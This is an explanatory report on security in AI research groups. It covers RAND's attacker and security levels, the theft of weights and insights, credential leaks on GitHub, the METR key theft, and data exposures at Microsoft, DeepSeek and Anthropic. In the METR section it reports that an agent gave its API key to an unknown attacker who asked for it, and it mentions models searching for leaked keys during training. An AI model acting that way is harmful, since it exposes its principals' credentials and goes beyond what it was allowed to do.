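# Security culture in AI research groups and the protection of advanced AI systems

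## What AI research groups protect, from whom, and what security culture means

Artificial intelligence research groups in universities, non-profit institutes and companies hold code, data, passwords and trained models that other people want to steal, copy or damage. Any technology employer has to guard some of this, but the trained models are specific to the field. A single model can cost well over $100 million to make, and it fits on a handful of disks. How well a group protects these things depends partly on its equipment and partly on its security culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how people handle access, secrets and risk when nobody is checking.

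### What a thief could take

An intruder in an AI group's systems might be after any of six things.

- Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever has them and enough hardware can run the model without its developer, and so without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.
- Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make training cheaper or models better. Some take tens of thousands of lines of code to carry out, while others fit into a couple of sentences.
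- Training code is the software that turns data and computing power into a model. It usually sits beside the code for testing the model and for serving it to customers.
- Data includes the text and images used in training as well as records about users and staff. Developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from brokers, so they have less exclusive control over it than over weights.
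- Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give a person or program access to a system. An API key, for example, lets a program use an online service, and the provider often bills the key's owner.
- Computing time on specialised processors is expensive, and a thief who gets in can spend it at the owner's cost.

Practitioners worry about protecting credentials and computing time. In the survey *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), people who build machine learning systems seemed more concerned about everyday threats, such as weak access control and resource theft, than about attacks aimed at the models.

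*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, argues for protecting weights first. Weights combine every expensive ingredient of a model in one digital object. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and anyone reproducing either would also need the data and the know-how. A thief with a copy of the weights needs only machines to run them on and the model's architecture (the layout of the network before training), which an expert might infer from the weights. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A developer also cannot recall a leaked model. RAND counted at least one case by then, arguably two, of a permanent leak of one of the most capable models of its day, and its references point to models from Meta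 and the French company Mistral.

Weights are nevertheless easier to guard. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, and its weights run to terabytes, which makes it easier to notice someone transferring a copy. Few people need to read all the weights, and most researchers can work through a software interface that does not give them a copy. The developer can therefore keep the weights on a few guarded servers, count the copies and limit how fast data leaves those servers.

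Algorithmic insights have no single natural storage place, according to RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). A training recipe may exist in code on developers' machines, internal documentation, chat messages and several people's memories, so locking away the code does not protect the other copies. The most valuable ideas also tend not to be the bulkiest. Participants in RAND's expert workshop said that an overheard phone call or a chat at a party could reveal an idea as compact as the transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

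Weights and insights are also useful to different thieves. A thief can use stolen weights at once, but they provide only one model, which newer ones will overtake. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief later trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for tuning a model on people's judgements of its answers. Obtaining it before publication would not have given a rival a model to run, but a rival that already had processors, data and engineers could have made each of its later models far more usable with it. So a criminal gang with modest hardware probably gains more from weights, though it could still sell an insight. A well-funded competitor, or a state that backs one, may gain more from insights. How long an insight gives an advantage depends on how soon somebody else discovers it, which can take weeks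 or years.

About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a laboratory that stole a year's worth of a leading laboratory's algorithmic improvements would benefit roughly as much as if it had tripled its hardware.

### RAND's scale of attackers and security levels

RAND ranks attackers in five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the resources behind a single operation. It pairs each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5.

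| Attacker class | Comparable operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some security skill, several days, up to $1,000 | A developer at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, including skilled hackers who attack at random. |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A developer at SL2 can probably stop most professional attacks of moderate effort or without a fixed target. |
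| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | A developer at SL3 can probably stop criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled staff. |
| OC4: leading state-backed groups | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | A developer at SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups. |
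| OC5: the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A developer at SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by these states. |

The budget in the bottom row is a million times the budget in the top row, so "secure" means little without a stated level. RAND also makes a weaker claim for the highest level. It says that SL1 to SL4 "can likely" hold off their attackers, but that SL5 could only plausibly be claimed to do so. In 2024 it added that no organisation could yet reach SL5.

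An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, or whose access somebody else takes over. An unhappy engineer has far less than a million dollars to spend, but RAND puts that engineer in OC3 with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment. A group at SL2 therefore has no real defense against its own staff, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for such a group.

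RAND lists many controls for each level, from multifactor login at the lowest to isolated networks at the highest. A developer can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers will target the weights.

The scale is more trustworthy at its lower levels, which describe familiar good practice, than at its upper levels, which are informed guesses about attackers whose work the public seldom sees. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any existing attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

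For the 2026 study, experts also rated how feasible each type of attack would be for each class of attacker. Several types looked feasible even for amateurs: using exposed credentials, exploiting misconfigurations (settings that leave a system more open than its owner intended), drawing on the knowledge of former employees, tricking staff, and tampering with software packages. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the success of these attacks mainly to human and process failures by the defender. A state agency would use them too, since they take few resources.

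### Culture and technology

In June 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on computer security, published *Cyber security culture principles*, which defines security culture as a workforce's "collective understanding of what is normal and valued" in computer security. Security also depends on technology, meaning the login systems, encryption, scanners and locked rooms that make some actions hard and others visible.

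Suppose a researcher wants to run a test overnight against a paid online model. Her laboratory keeps its API keys in an encrypted vault, and getting one properly takes perhaps ten minutes of requests and set-up. She still has a key on her screen from an earlier job, so she pastes it into her notebook, a file that mixes code, notes and results and that researchers share freely. Three weeks later, a colleague adds the notebook to the folder they publish with their paper, and now anybody can use the key.

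The vault worked as intended. The key was exposed because pasting it into a file seemed normal, and because the colleague either did not look or did not think it worth mentioning. Culture also affects how the researcher responds. If she expects blame, she may quietly delete the file, although a stranger may already have copied the key. If she expects help, she will report the mistake and have the key cancelled within the hour. A scanner that blocks uploads containing keys could have caught this mistake, but somebody has to install it and leave it on when a deadline is close.

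The NCSC says that security improvements work only where the culture supports them. This is official advice for organisations in general, and nobody has measured whether it holds for AI groups. Researchers have studied whether people who build machine-learning systems think about security. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites two earlier interview studies. In one, covering 28 organisations, most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. In the other, practitioners had little awareness of security and privacy threats because they put functionality first. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) investigated why companies leave out defences that they consider important.

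All of this work concerns attacks on models, such as inputs designed to fool them or extract training data. It did not measure how often researchers leave access keys in notebooks. But people who regard security as another department's job when they design a model probably take the same view when they save a file.

### Where the open habits come from

Machine learning developed in universities, and academic machine learning rewards researchers for sharing their work. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Among papers with experiments, the share that offered open code and used open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Researchers adopted these practices mostly because their peers did. The rise began before conferences started asking authors to fill in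 reproducibility checklists, and the checklists had no clear effect on its pace.

Researchers also had something to gain from publishing their code. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) reports that papers with public code at five top machine-learning and computer-vision conferences from 2021 to 2025 collected, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it. They point out that this is a correlation, and better papers may simply come with code more often. Even so, a doctoral student who needs citations will see a reason to publish code.

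The other habit is working fast. The conferences that Coakley and colleagues examined published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, and work done at that pace leaves tasks unfinished. Hicsonmez and colleagues list the usual excuses for not releasing code, including that nobody had time to tidy it and that the developer, often an intern, has left. They object to these excuses on scientific grounds. The same circumstances are also a security concern, because untidied code may contain forgotten access keys and someone has to close a departed intern's accounts.

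Deliberately publishing code benefits science and is not a security lapse. The risk comes from the release routine, because someone must decide each time which files to publish, and the folder that holds the code may also contain material that should stay private.

Companies then hired the people who had learned to work this way. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new doctorates in the field now go straight into industry, and *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the AI Index, an annual statistical report, for the figure that companies produced 90% of notable models in 2024. These researchers seem to have brought their habits with them. Coakley and colleagues compared the documentation in papers by academics alone with that in papers with at least one industry author, across 378 combinations of year,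 conference and type of documentation. Academic papers did better in 177 and industry papers in 200, a split consistent with chance. Before 2018, academic papers had usually done better.

That result covers only what companies chose to publish, and they have become more selective. Industry's share of papers at these conferences has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Coakley and colleagues suspect that the remaining industry papers are essentially academic research, done by people with academic backgrounds on topics that no longer give a competitive edge. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of papers with public code dropped in 2025 at all five conferences they studied, and they list legal, security and competitive concerns among companies' reasons for withholding code.

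A company can publish very little, though, and still let its staff, even newly hired engineers, read a great deal of its internal work. According to a Reuters investigation that The Indian Express carried in November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to preserve a fairly open research culture among their staff, to attract researchers and encourage conversations that lead to discoveries. At OpenAI, for instance, most code sat in one shared repository.

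Universities are only partly responsible. Companies also hurry because their rivals do. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, was describing this commercial competition when he wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". In response, OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

### Why the evidence is uneven

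Most of what outsiders know about security inside AI groups comes from people with a stake in how it is reported. A company that suffers a break-in usually controls the logs and chooses what to release. In late October 2026, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached chat channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the exposed data as some business contact details and basic account records. The two accounts differ on whether discussions of sensitive model details were exposed, and outsiders cannot tell which is right.

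Security vendors have the opposite incentive, because they profit when a problem looks serious and their product can find it. Their findings are often correct, and researchers can check some of them, but the problems they report tend to be faults that a scanner can detect. Computer Weekly, a British trade publication, said in its coverage of the NCSC principles that suppliers struggle to sell the idea of security culture, so it often takes second place to products and services.

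Journalists learn what both kinds of account leave out by talking to staff, usually on condition of anonymity. Reuters relied on five unnamed people for much of its description of OpenAI's practices. It described them only as familiar with the matter, so readers cannot judge how much they saw or whether they hold a grudge against the company. Criminal charges add names, dates and documents, but they remain accusations until a court rules.

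The largest gap in the record is thefts that nobody notices. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a conversation leaves no trace. RAND reports that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anybody discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Known cases will therefore overrepresent careless attackers and victims who were watching for theft or had to disclose it. A laboratory may have no reported incidents because it is well defended or because nobody reads its logs.

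## Leaked credentials: a survey of fifty AI companies and a theft at METR

Leaked credentials are easier to study than thefts that nobody notices, because many of them end up in public code that anybody can search. Most of the figures come from companies that sell tools for finding such leaks. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, has also published a detailed account of how a thief obtained and used one of its keys.

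### How a key gets into public code

AI groups publish much of their code on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. A project on GitHub is called a repository, and each saved change to it is called a commit. The repository keeps every commit so that programmers can go back to an earlier version. If a researcher commits a file containing an API key and deletes the key in a new commit the next day, the key is still in the earlier commit, where anyone who can read the repository can find it.

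In *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, the cloud security company Wiz reported that notebooks leak more keys than any other type of file, based on a scan of thousands of public repositories over about a month in 2025. Some people type the key into the code or a comment, but keys also leak when people handle them properly. One developer loaded a key from outside the notebook, as recommended, but then printed the loaded settings, and the notebook saved the printout along with the code. Programmers can tell Git, the software that records the commits, to leave out certain files, but that helps little here because Git can't leave out a notebook's output without leaving out the whole notebook.

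Developers also put keys in configuration files, often because they are following set-up instructions. Many now connect language models to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and the official guides for several popular tools show the key typed straight into a file. A newcomer who follows them has no reason to think this is a bad habit. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a yearly report from GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets, counted 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for the protocol on public GitHub in 2025. At least 2,117 of them worked when GitGuardian found them.

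AI coding assistants may have made leaks more common for a while. GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of the 2025 commits written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, leaked a key, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. It also says Claude Code's monthly rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people working without an assistant. These figures are inconsistent, because a yearly average of 3.2% cannot be higher than a monthly peak of 3.1%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

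### Why deleting the key does not help

Deleting the whole repository does not solve the problem either. *What do you do if you inadvertently expose sensitive data on GitHub?*, part of The Turing Way's handbook for researchers, warns that old commits may survive in other people's copies, in GitHub's cached pages and in pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into a project.

Forks cause a less obvious problem. A fork is a copy of a repository under another account, and GitHub stores a public repository and all its forks in one shared network. Leon, in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, showed that if someone forks a project, commits a key to the fork and then deletes the fork, the commit can still be opened through the original project. A reader needs the commit's identifier, a long string of digits and letters, but GitHub accepts as few as the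 first four characters if no other commit shares them. There are only 65,536 four-character combinations, so a program can try them all. An outside archive of GitHub activity also lists identifiers going back a decade.

Leon, writing for Truffle Security, which also makes a secret scanner, tried this on three often-forked repositories belonging to a large AI company and found 40 valid API keys in deleted forks. People had apparently forked a repository, pasted a key into an example file, and deleted the fork when they finished their work. The keys probably belonged to these users rather than to the AI company. In another case, a technology company deleted a repository as soon as Leon reported a private key in it, but he could still read the key through somebody else's fork. GitHub's documentation describes this behaviour as intended.

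The reliable remedy is to cancel the key and issue a new one. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* makes this the first step, before cleaning up the history. Many owners never do it. More than 64% of the credentials that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026. GitGuardian blames organisations' habit of copying one key into many systems, which means that replacing it might break something. GitHub can automatically warn some service providers when it detects one of their keys, but Wiz found that most of these providers do not cancel the key, for fear of disrupting a customer's work.

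Krebs on Security (2025), a news site about computer crime, reported on 1 May 2025 that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published a private xAI key on GitHub and that the key had been usable for two months. GitGuardian had alerted the employee nearly two months earlier, according to Wiz's *xAI leaked API key* (2025). The key gave access to at least 60 private and unreleased models, some of them tuned on sensitive data from Musk's other companies. An API key lets a stranger query a model that the developer has not released, but it does not give access to the model's weights.

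In July, Krebs on Security reported a second leak. Marko Elez, who worked for the US Department of Government Efficiency, had published a key that gave access to more than four dozen xAI models. xAI's security therefore depended on the habits of someone outside the company as well as its own staff.

### Wiz's survey of the Forbes AI 50

In November 2025, Wiz published its *Exposure Report* on leaked secrets at the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a yearly list of prominent private AI companies that ranges from Anthropic to small start-ups. Wiz's researchers looked well beyond the companies' official repositories, searching full commit histories, forks, deleted forks, gists (short pieces of code that people share on GitHub) and workflow logs (records of automated jobs that build or test software).

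Wiz also searched the personal GitHub accounts of people connected with each company. It started with people GitHub publicly lists as members, then added followers, contributors, and people whose profiles mentioned the company or who turned up on related sites. It then checked which of these people really belonged to the company. In Wiz's earlier scan, 56% of the secrets that could affect a company were in employees' personal repositories, which a company's own scanner may never examine.

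Wiz reports that 65% of the companies had leaked at least one "verified" secret, but does not explain how it verified them. Researchers usually verify a key by testing whether the service still accepts it, as GitGuardian did where it could in a study of exposed servers. Wiz's earlier scan also counted only validated secrets, to exclude dummy keys and false alarms.

Reports differ on what the 65% is a percentage of. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* gives the base as 50 firms, and so does the overview of Wiz's own post. Further down the post, Wiz says it left out "the few without a GitHub presence", and SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub* describes the figure as a share of firms with a GitHub footprint. The second version must be right, because 65% of 50 is 32.5 companies. Wiz does not give the exact number,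 but 30 of 46 or 31 of 48 would both round to 65%, so roughly 30 companies had leaked secrets.

The smallest company with a leak had no public repositories and 14 members on GitHub, so a company that publishes nothing there can still be exposed through its staff's accounts. The largest company without a leak had 60 public repositories and 28 members. Wiz thinks this company probably manages its secrets well. That is plausible, but it is only one company, and it may have been lucky or have leaked something Wiz's tools missed.

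LangChain, which makes tools for building applications on language models, had exposed several keys to its own monitoring platform, some of which carried permission to manage the company's account. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic speech, had left a key in a configuration file of the kind described above. The most serious leak involved a company that Wiz did not have permission to name. A token left in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models, and a thief might have been able to copy their weights. Employees of the same company had also leaked keys that exposed the training data for many private models. Wiz does not report that anyone used the leaked credentials.

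LangChain and ElevenLabs fixed their leaks promptly, but almost half of Wiz's warnings either failed to reach the company or got no reply. Many companies had no official channel for receiving them. Such a poor response may not be unusual. In 2025 GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails about leaked cryptographic keys to 600 organisations, including several of the largest companies in the United States, and fewer than 10% replied.

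Wiz sells a secret scanner, and the first recommendation in its post is that companies scan for secrets. It set out to show that any AI company with a large enough presence on GitHub "DEFINITELY has exposed secrets". To its credit, it reported finding no leaks at about a third of the companies. Outsiders cannot check the result because Wiz named only two of the companies that leaked secrets.

### Whether AI companies leak more than others

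Wiz's *2025 State of Code Security*, the nearest comparison, found that 61% of organisations had cloud secrets in public repositories, close to the 65% for AI companies. But Wiz arrived at the two figures differently. The 61% covers one kind of secret and comes from data that Wiz collected through its own products in 2024, so the organisations were presumably its customers. For the AI companies, Wiz searched deleted forks and personal accounts and looked for key types that other scanners overlook. A deeper search should find more leaks, so the figure for organisations in general might have been well above 61% if Wiz had searched them the same way, although they may also be larger than the typical AI start-up and have more code to leak from.

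Other counts are also hard to compare. In its earlier scan, Wiz found exposed secrets at around 20% of the organisations it checked, but it had not chosen them systematically. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored in 2025, but a company may have hundreds of repositories, so this figure can't be compared directly with a share of companies. This evidence doesn't show that AI companies are more careless than other software firms, but it suggests that they are not noticeably more careful, even though some of their keys give access to unreleased models.

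GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Public commits grew by about 43%, so the number of leaks per commit fell slightly. Leaked keys for AI services rose much faster, by 81%, to 1,275,105. Some of that increase may come from better detection, because GitGuardian added many detectors for AI services during the year and can now recognise keys it would once have filed as generic. But it also found 113,000 new keys for the Chinese developer DeepSeek alone. New services are a particular problem because it takes time to update scanners to recognise their keys.

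Most of these keys belong to users of AI services, and only a few to the companies that develop models. The number still matters to research groups because a large supply of working keys gives thieves a reason to keep looking. Some AI models have also searched for leaked keys during training, as the section on research sandboxes describes.

Of the internal repositories that GitGuardian monitored, 32.2% contained a secret, nearly six times the share of public ones. Of the internal incidents it recorded in 2025, 28% took place entirely outside code, in chat, ticketing and documentation tools, where people paste keys to solve an urgent problem. GitGuardian believes teams are less careful in private because they think nobody outside is looking. An intruder who gets into one internal system may therefore find the keys to several others.

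### Why a large group should expect a leak

Suppose that each person in a group has a 0.1% chance of leaking a key in a given year, and that one person's leak makes nobody else's more or less likely. The 0.1% is an invented figure. The chance that a particular person does not leak is 0.999, so the chance that nobody in a group of *n* people leaks is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(at least one leak) = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

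For 20 people this comes to 1 − 0.980, or about 2%, and for 2,000 people 1 − 0.135, or about 86%. A small laboratory could go decades without a leak, while a large company with equally careful staff should expect about two a year.

Colleagues copy the same templates, follow the same guides and face the same deadlines, so they tend to make mistakes at the same time. If nobody leaks anything in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth the group adopts a faulty template that raises everyone's risk to 1%, each person's average risk is still 0.1% a year. The chance of at least one leak among 2,000 people in any given year is now only about 10%, but in the bad year there will be around 20 leaks. For the group of 20, the chance hardly changes, at 1.8%. Assuming independence can therefore overstate the chance that a large group has a leak in a given year and understate the number of leaks in its worst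 year.

The formula also treats all people and keys alike. Some people handle many more keys than others, and one key may open a test account while another opens every unreleased model. Scanning and training can lower the 0.1%, but a company with thousands of staff would be unwise to assume that nobody will ever make a mistake, so it also has to limit what a thief can do with any one key.

### The theft at METR in March 2026

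METR had tried to keep its most sensitive material separate from the rest. Developers give it access to models before release and sometimes share confidential details about them. METR sorts what it holds into four tiers, with barriers around the top two.

| Tier | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts that METR has released | None listed |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and outputs from public models | Keys to public models |
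| Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or outputs that include reasoning the developer normally hides | Keys to private models, to hidden reasoning, or to models without their usual safeguards |
| Highly sensitive information | Details of model designs and training, release dates, internal incidents | None listed |

METR (2026) published its account on 31 August. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on a personal machine rented from Amazon's cloud service. The researcher had no access to the two upper tiers but had put a METR key for public models on the machine. A web application, which was supposed to require a Google login, let the researcher manage the agents from anywhere.

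The application was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model had written most of it from plain-language requests. Its login check had a fault that made it fail open, so an error let everybody in. The owner sees nothing unusual when this happens, whereas an error that locked everybody out would soon be noticed. The application was open to anyone on the internet for several days.

METR suspects that the attacker found the application through certificate transparency lists, which are public records of websites' security certificates. A new site appears there almost immediately, and an attacker can search the names for words connected with language models or agents. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent supplied it. The attacker also added their own login key to the machine so that they could return later.

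Over about three weeks, the attacker used the stolen key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits. The login had been open for only days, but the key kept working until METR cancelled it. A scan of public code would not have caught this leak, because the key never appeared there.

METR gives several reasons for not noticing the theft. Its evaluations use very large numbers of tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, so heavy use did not look strange. The provider's systems had begun to refuse some requests because of the volume, but METR's staff were used to such errors, many of them spurious, when they tested unreleased models. Its internal dashboard did not show the refused requests to every user. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to check, and METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

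Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month on AI services. According to their Reddit post, someone used their stolen Google key for two days in February and left them owing $82,314. Google told them that customers are responsible for protecting their own keys. Free credits spared METR that sort of loss, but they also meant it didn't receive a bill that could have alerted it to the theft, as most companies would.

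Once METR realised that the extra usage did not come from an evaluation, it traced the key to the researcher's machine. It withdrew all of the researcher's access, stopped the machine, copied its contents for investigation, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. It also told the developer that had supplied the credits. METR's security consultancy, Calif, checked the findings and looked for further damage. METR concluded that the attacker had taken only that key.

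The most important failure was putting a work key on a personal machine, outside the systems METR monitored and isolated. METR held a SOC 2 Type I certificate, an auditor's opinion on how an organisation has designed its controls at a given date, but this gives little assurance about machines the organisation does not run. METR has since "clarified and expanded" its rules on keeping its credentials and data off outside devices, which suggests the earlier rules were not entirely clear. It now reviews the security of any application a researcher wants to put on the public internet, and has added spending alerts to keys where it can.

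The tiers limited the damage. METR had deliberately made the tier for public models easy to use, which let the researcher work quickly, and the thief who stole the key got access only to models that anybody could pay for. The theft of a key to an unreleased model, or to one without its safeguards, would have been much more serious for the developers who trust METR with that access.

### Attackers probe METR in May 2026

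In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. They appeared to want money and may have sought access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords on its login services, scanned each new service as it appeared and sent staff deceptive messages. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

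Around the same time, METR's public website for reading transcripts of AI agents at work let visitors query a database, and because of a bug they could also reach unpublished results. The database was supposed to hold only second-tier material, but someone had accidentally included data from sensitive models, which belonged in the third tier. The separation between tiers had worked in March, but by May it had failed and METR had not noticed.

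An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. METR took the query service offline and paid the researcher a bounty. The attackers had also probed the service in passing, before METR knew about the campaign. METR had switched it off during the first shutdown and, still unaware of the bug, switched it back on a few days later, but the attackers did not try it again. METR says it has no evidence that they found the bug or read any private data. To reach the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to exploit the bug, pick out the right files and download them without causing a single error message, which METR considers highly unlikely.

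This account is METR's own. Before publishing the post, METR showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made some minor wording changes as a result. Press reports such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* add no independent evidence. Still, the account is unusually frank about METR's mistakes, including some that no outsider would have known about.

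METR has since moved its public applications to a separate environment, so a wrong setting in one of them should no longer expose internal data. It has also hired a head of security, made its credentials expire sooner, and begun monitoring its keys for unusual use.

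## Private files published by mistake at Microsoft, DeepSeek and Anthropic

Microsoft, DeepSeek and Anthropic have all exposed private files by mistake, by putting them on systems where anyone with the right address could access them. Each company fixed the problem only after an outsider pointed it out.

### Microsoft's storage link, 2020 to 2023

Microsoft's AI research division had a public GitHub repository that offered code and models for image recognition. The repository linked to the model files in Azure Storage, Microsoft's cloud storage service. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link gave access to the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data.

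The link contained a shared access signature, a signed code that lets anyone with the link get in without a password. Whoever creates such a link chooses how much it covers (from one file to a whole account), what visitors may do (from reading to full control) and when it expires. Microsoft (2023) recommends an expiry time of an hour or less. It also recommends least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access needed for its task. The researchers' link gave full control of the whole account until October 2051.

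Azure set no upper limit on the expiry date. Someone first put a link on GitHub in July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021, somebody extended it by thirty years, to 2051, presumably because the downloads had just stopped working and they didn't want to deal with the problem again. Wiz does not say whether the original link gave the same wide access. If it did, the account was open for almost three years.

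An administrator checking the account would have thought it was private. When someone creates such a link, their browser fetches the account's main key and signs the link on their own computer. Azure keeps no record of the link, so an administrator cannot list the links in circulation. The owner can log when links are used, but has to turn on logging for each account and pay extra for it. Links that nobody has used do not appear in the logs. The owner can disable a link only by replacing the account's key, which also disables every other link signed with that key.

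The private data included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages from 359 employees. Microsoft described the exposed information as "unique to two former Microsoft employees" and said that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. The two accounts are compatible, since the messages came from these two people's conversations with colleagues, but Microsoft's account leaves out that the messages came from several hundred people. It also doesn't mention the passwords, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them still worked.

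Visitors had full control, so they could delete or replace files as well as read them. The models were in a format that can run code when a program loads it. An attacker could have hidden malicious code in them, and people who followed Microsoft's instructions would have run it on their own machines. The private backups mainly put Microsoft and its staff at risk, but a tampered model could have harmed researchers anywhere who trusted the official Microsoft repository. Wiz does not report that anyone tampered with the files.

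Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage and reported it on 22 June 2023. Microsoft disabled it two days later. Microsoft's scanner, which rechecks all of the company's public repositories, had already flagged the link, but the finding was "incorrectly marked as a false positive". Microsoft says it has fixed the cause. It also supplies GitHub with a detector for such links. The detector used to flag links to sensitive content such as private cryptographic keys, and Microsoft has extended it to any link with excessive permissions or an expiry date too far in the future.

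Wiz recommends using a separate storage account for anything a company shares with outsiders. Then even a link as broad as this one would have exposed only public files, although visitors could still have replaced the models.

Trend Micro, another security vendor, has investigated Microsoft links that grant too much access. Microsoft responded that using a link to access other people's data breaks the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, and asked researchers to report suspicious links without opening them. This protects the data, but researchers who comply cannot say how much a link exposes, which makes their warnings vaguer and easier to dismiss.

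### DeepSeek's open database, January 2025

After the R1 model made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, Wiz checked how secure DeepSeek's systems looked from outside. It found about 30 DeepSeek addresses, most of them harmless, such as a status page and documentation. It then checked for connections other than the usual web ones and within minutes found a database that required no password.

The database ran on ClickHouse, software for searching large amounts of data quickly, and included a web page where any visitor could run queries. One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They contained users' chats in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services. According to WIRED's *Exposed DeepSeek Database Revealed Chat Prompts and Internal Data*, the exposed data included users' authentication tokens. Visitors had full control of the database.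 Depending on the database's settings, they might also have been able to fetch passwords and other files from the server. Wiz did not try this because it considered such queries too intrusive.

Wiz wasn't sure how to reach DeepSeek, so it sent out its findings on Wednesday 29 January without knowing who would read them. DeepSeek had secured the database by the time Wiz published its post that same day. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to WIRED's questions, and Fortune (2025) relied on Wiz for its report. The public account therefore comes almost entirely from Wiz, which sells cloud security, although it gave specific addresses and described the table in detail.

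Nobody has said how long the database was open. The earliest log entry was 23 days old, but the database could have opened after that entry, or much earlier if DeepSeek routinely deleted old logs. Wiz used simple methods and needed only minutes, so other people could easily have found the database first, but there is no public evidence that anyone did. DeepSeek may have records of earlier visitors, but users whose chats were in the table have no way to check.

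Wiz does not explain why the database accepted queries from strangers. Someone may have left a default setting in place or switched off the login for convenience. One of the two addresses began with "dev", a common label for development servers, so staff may have considered the database an internal test system. DeepSeek could have found the problem by scanning its own addresses from outside, as Wiz did.

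### Anthropic's unpublished drafts, March 2026

On 26 March 2026, the business magazine Fortune reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog were open to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*). The files were in the company's content management system, which stores the text, images and documents for its website. Most seemed to be leftover images, banners and logos, but one was a draft post about an unreleased model, called both Mythos and Capybara, which Anthropic described as the most capable it had trained. Other files described an invitation-only retreat for the heads of large European companies, and the title of one image mentioned an employee's parental leave.

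The content management system (CMS) made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and apparently nobody had marked these files private. Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said its AI tools had nothing to do with it. It called the material "early drafts of content considered for publication" and said customer data, AI systems and core infrastructure were not involved.

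Quartz credits Nolan with finding the files and says two security researchers, Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge and Roy Paz of LayerX Security, assessed them at Fortune's request. *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, an independent developer's reconstruction on iter.ca, says Fortune got the draft post from the two researchers.

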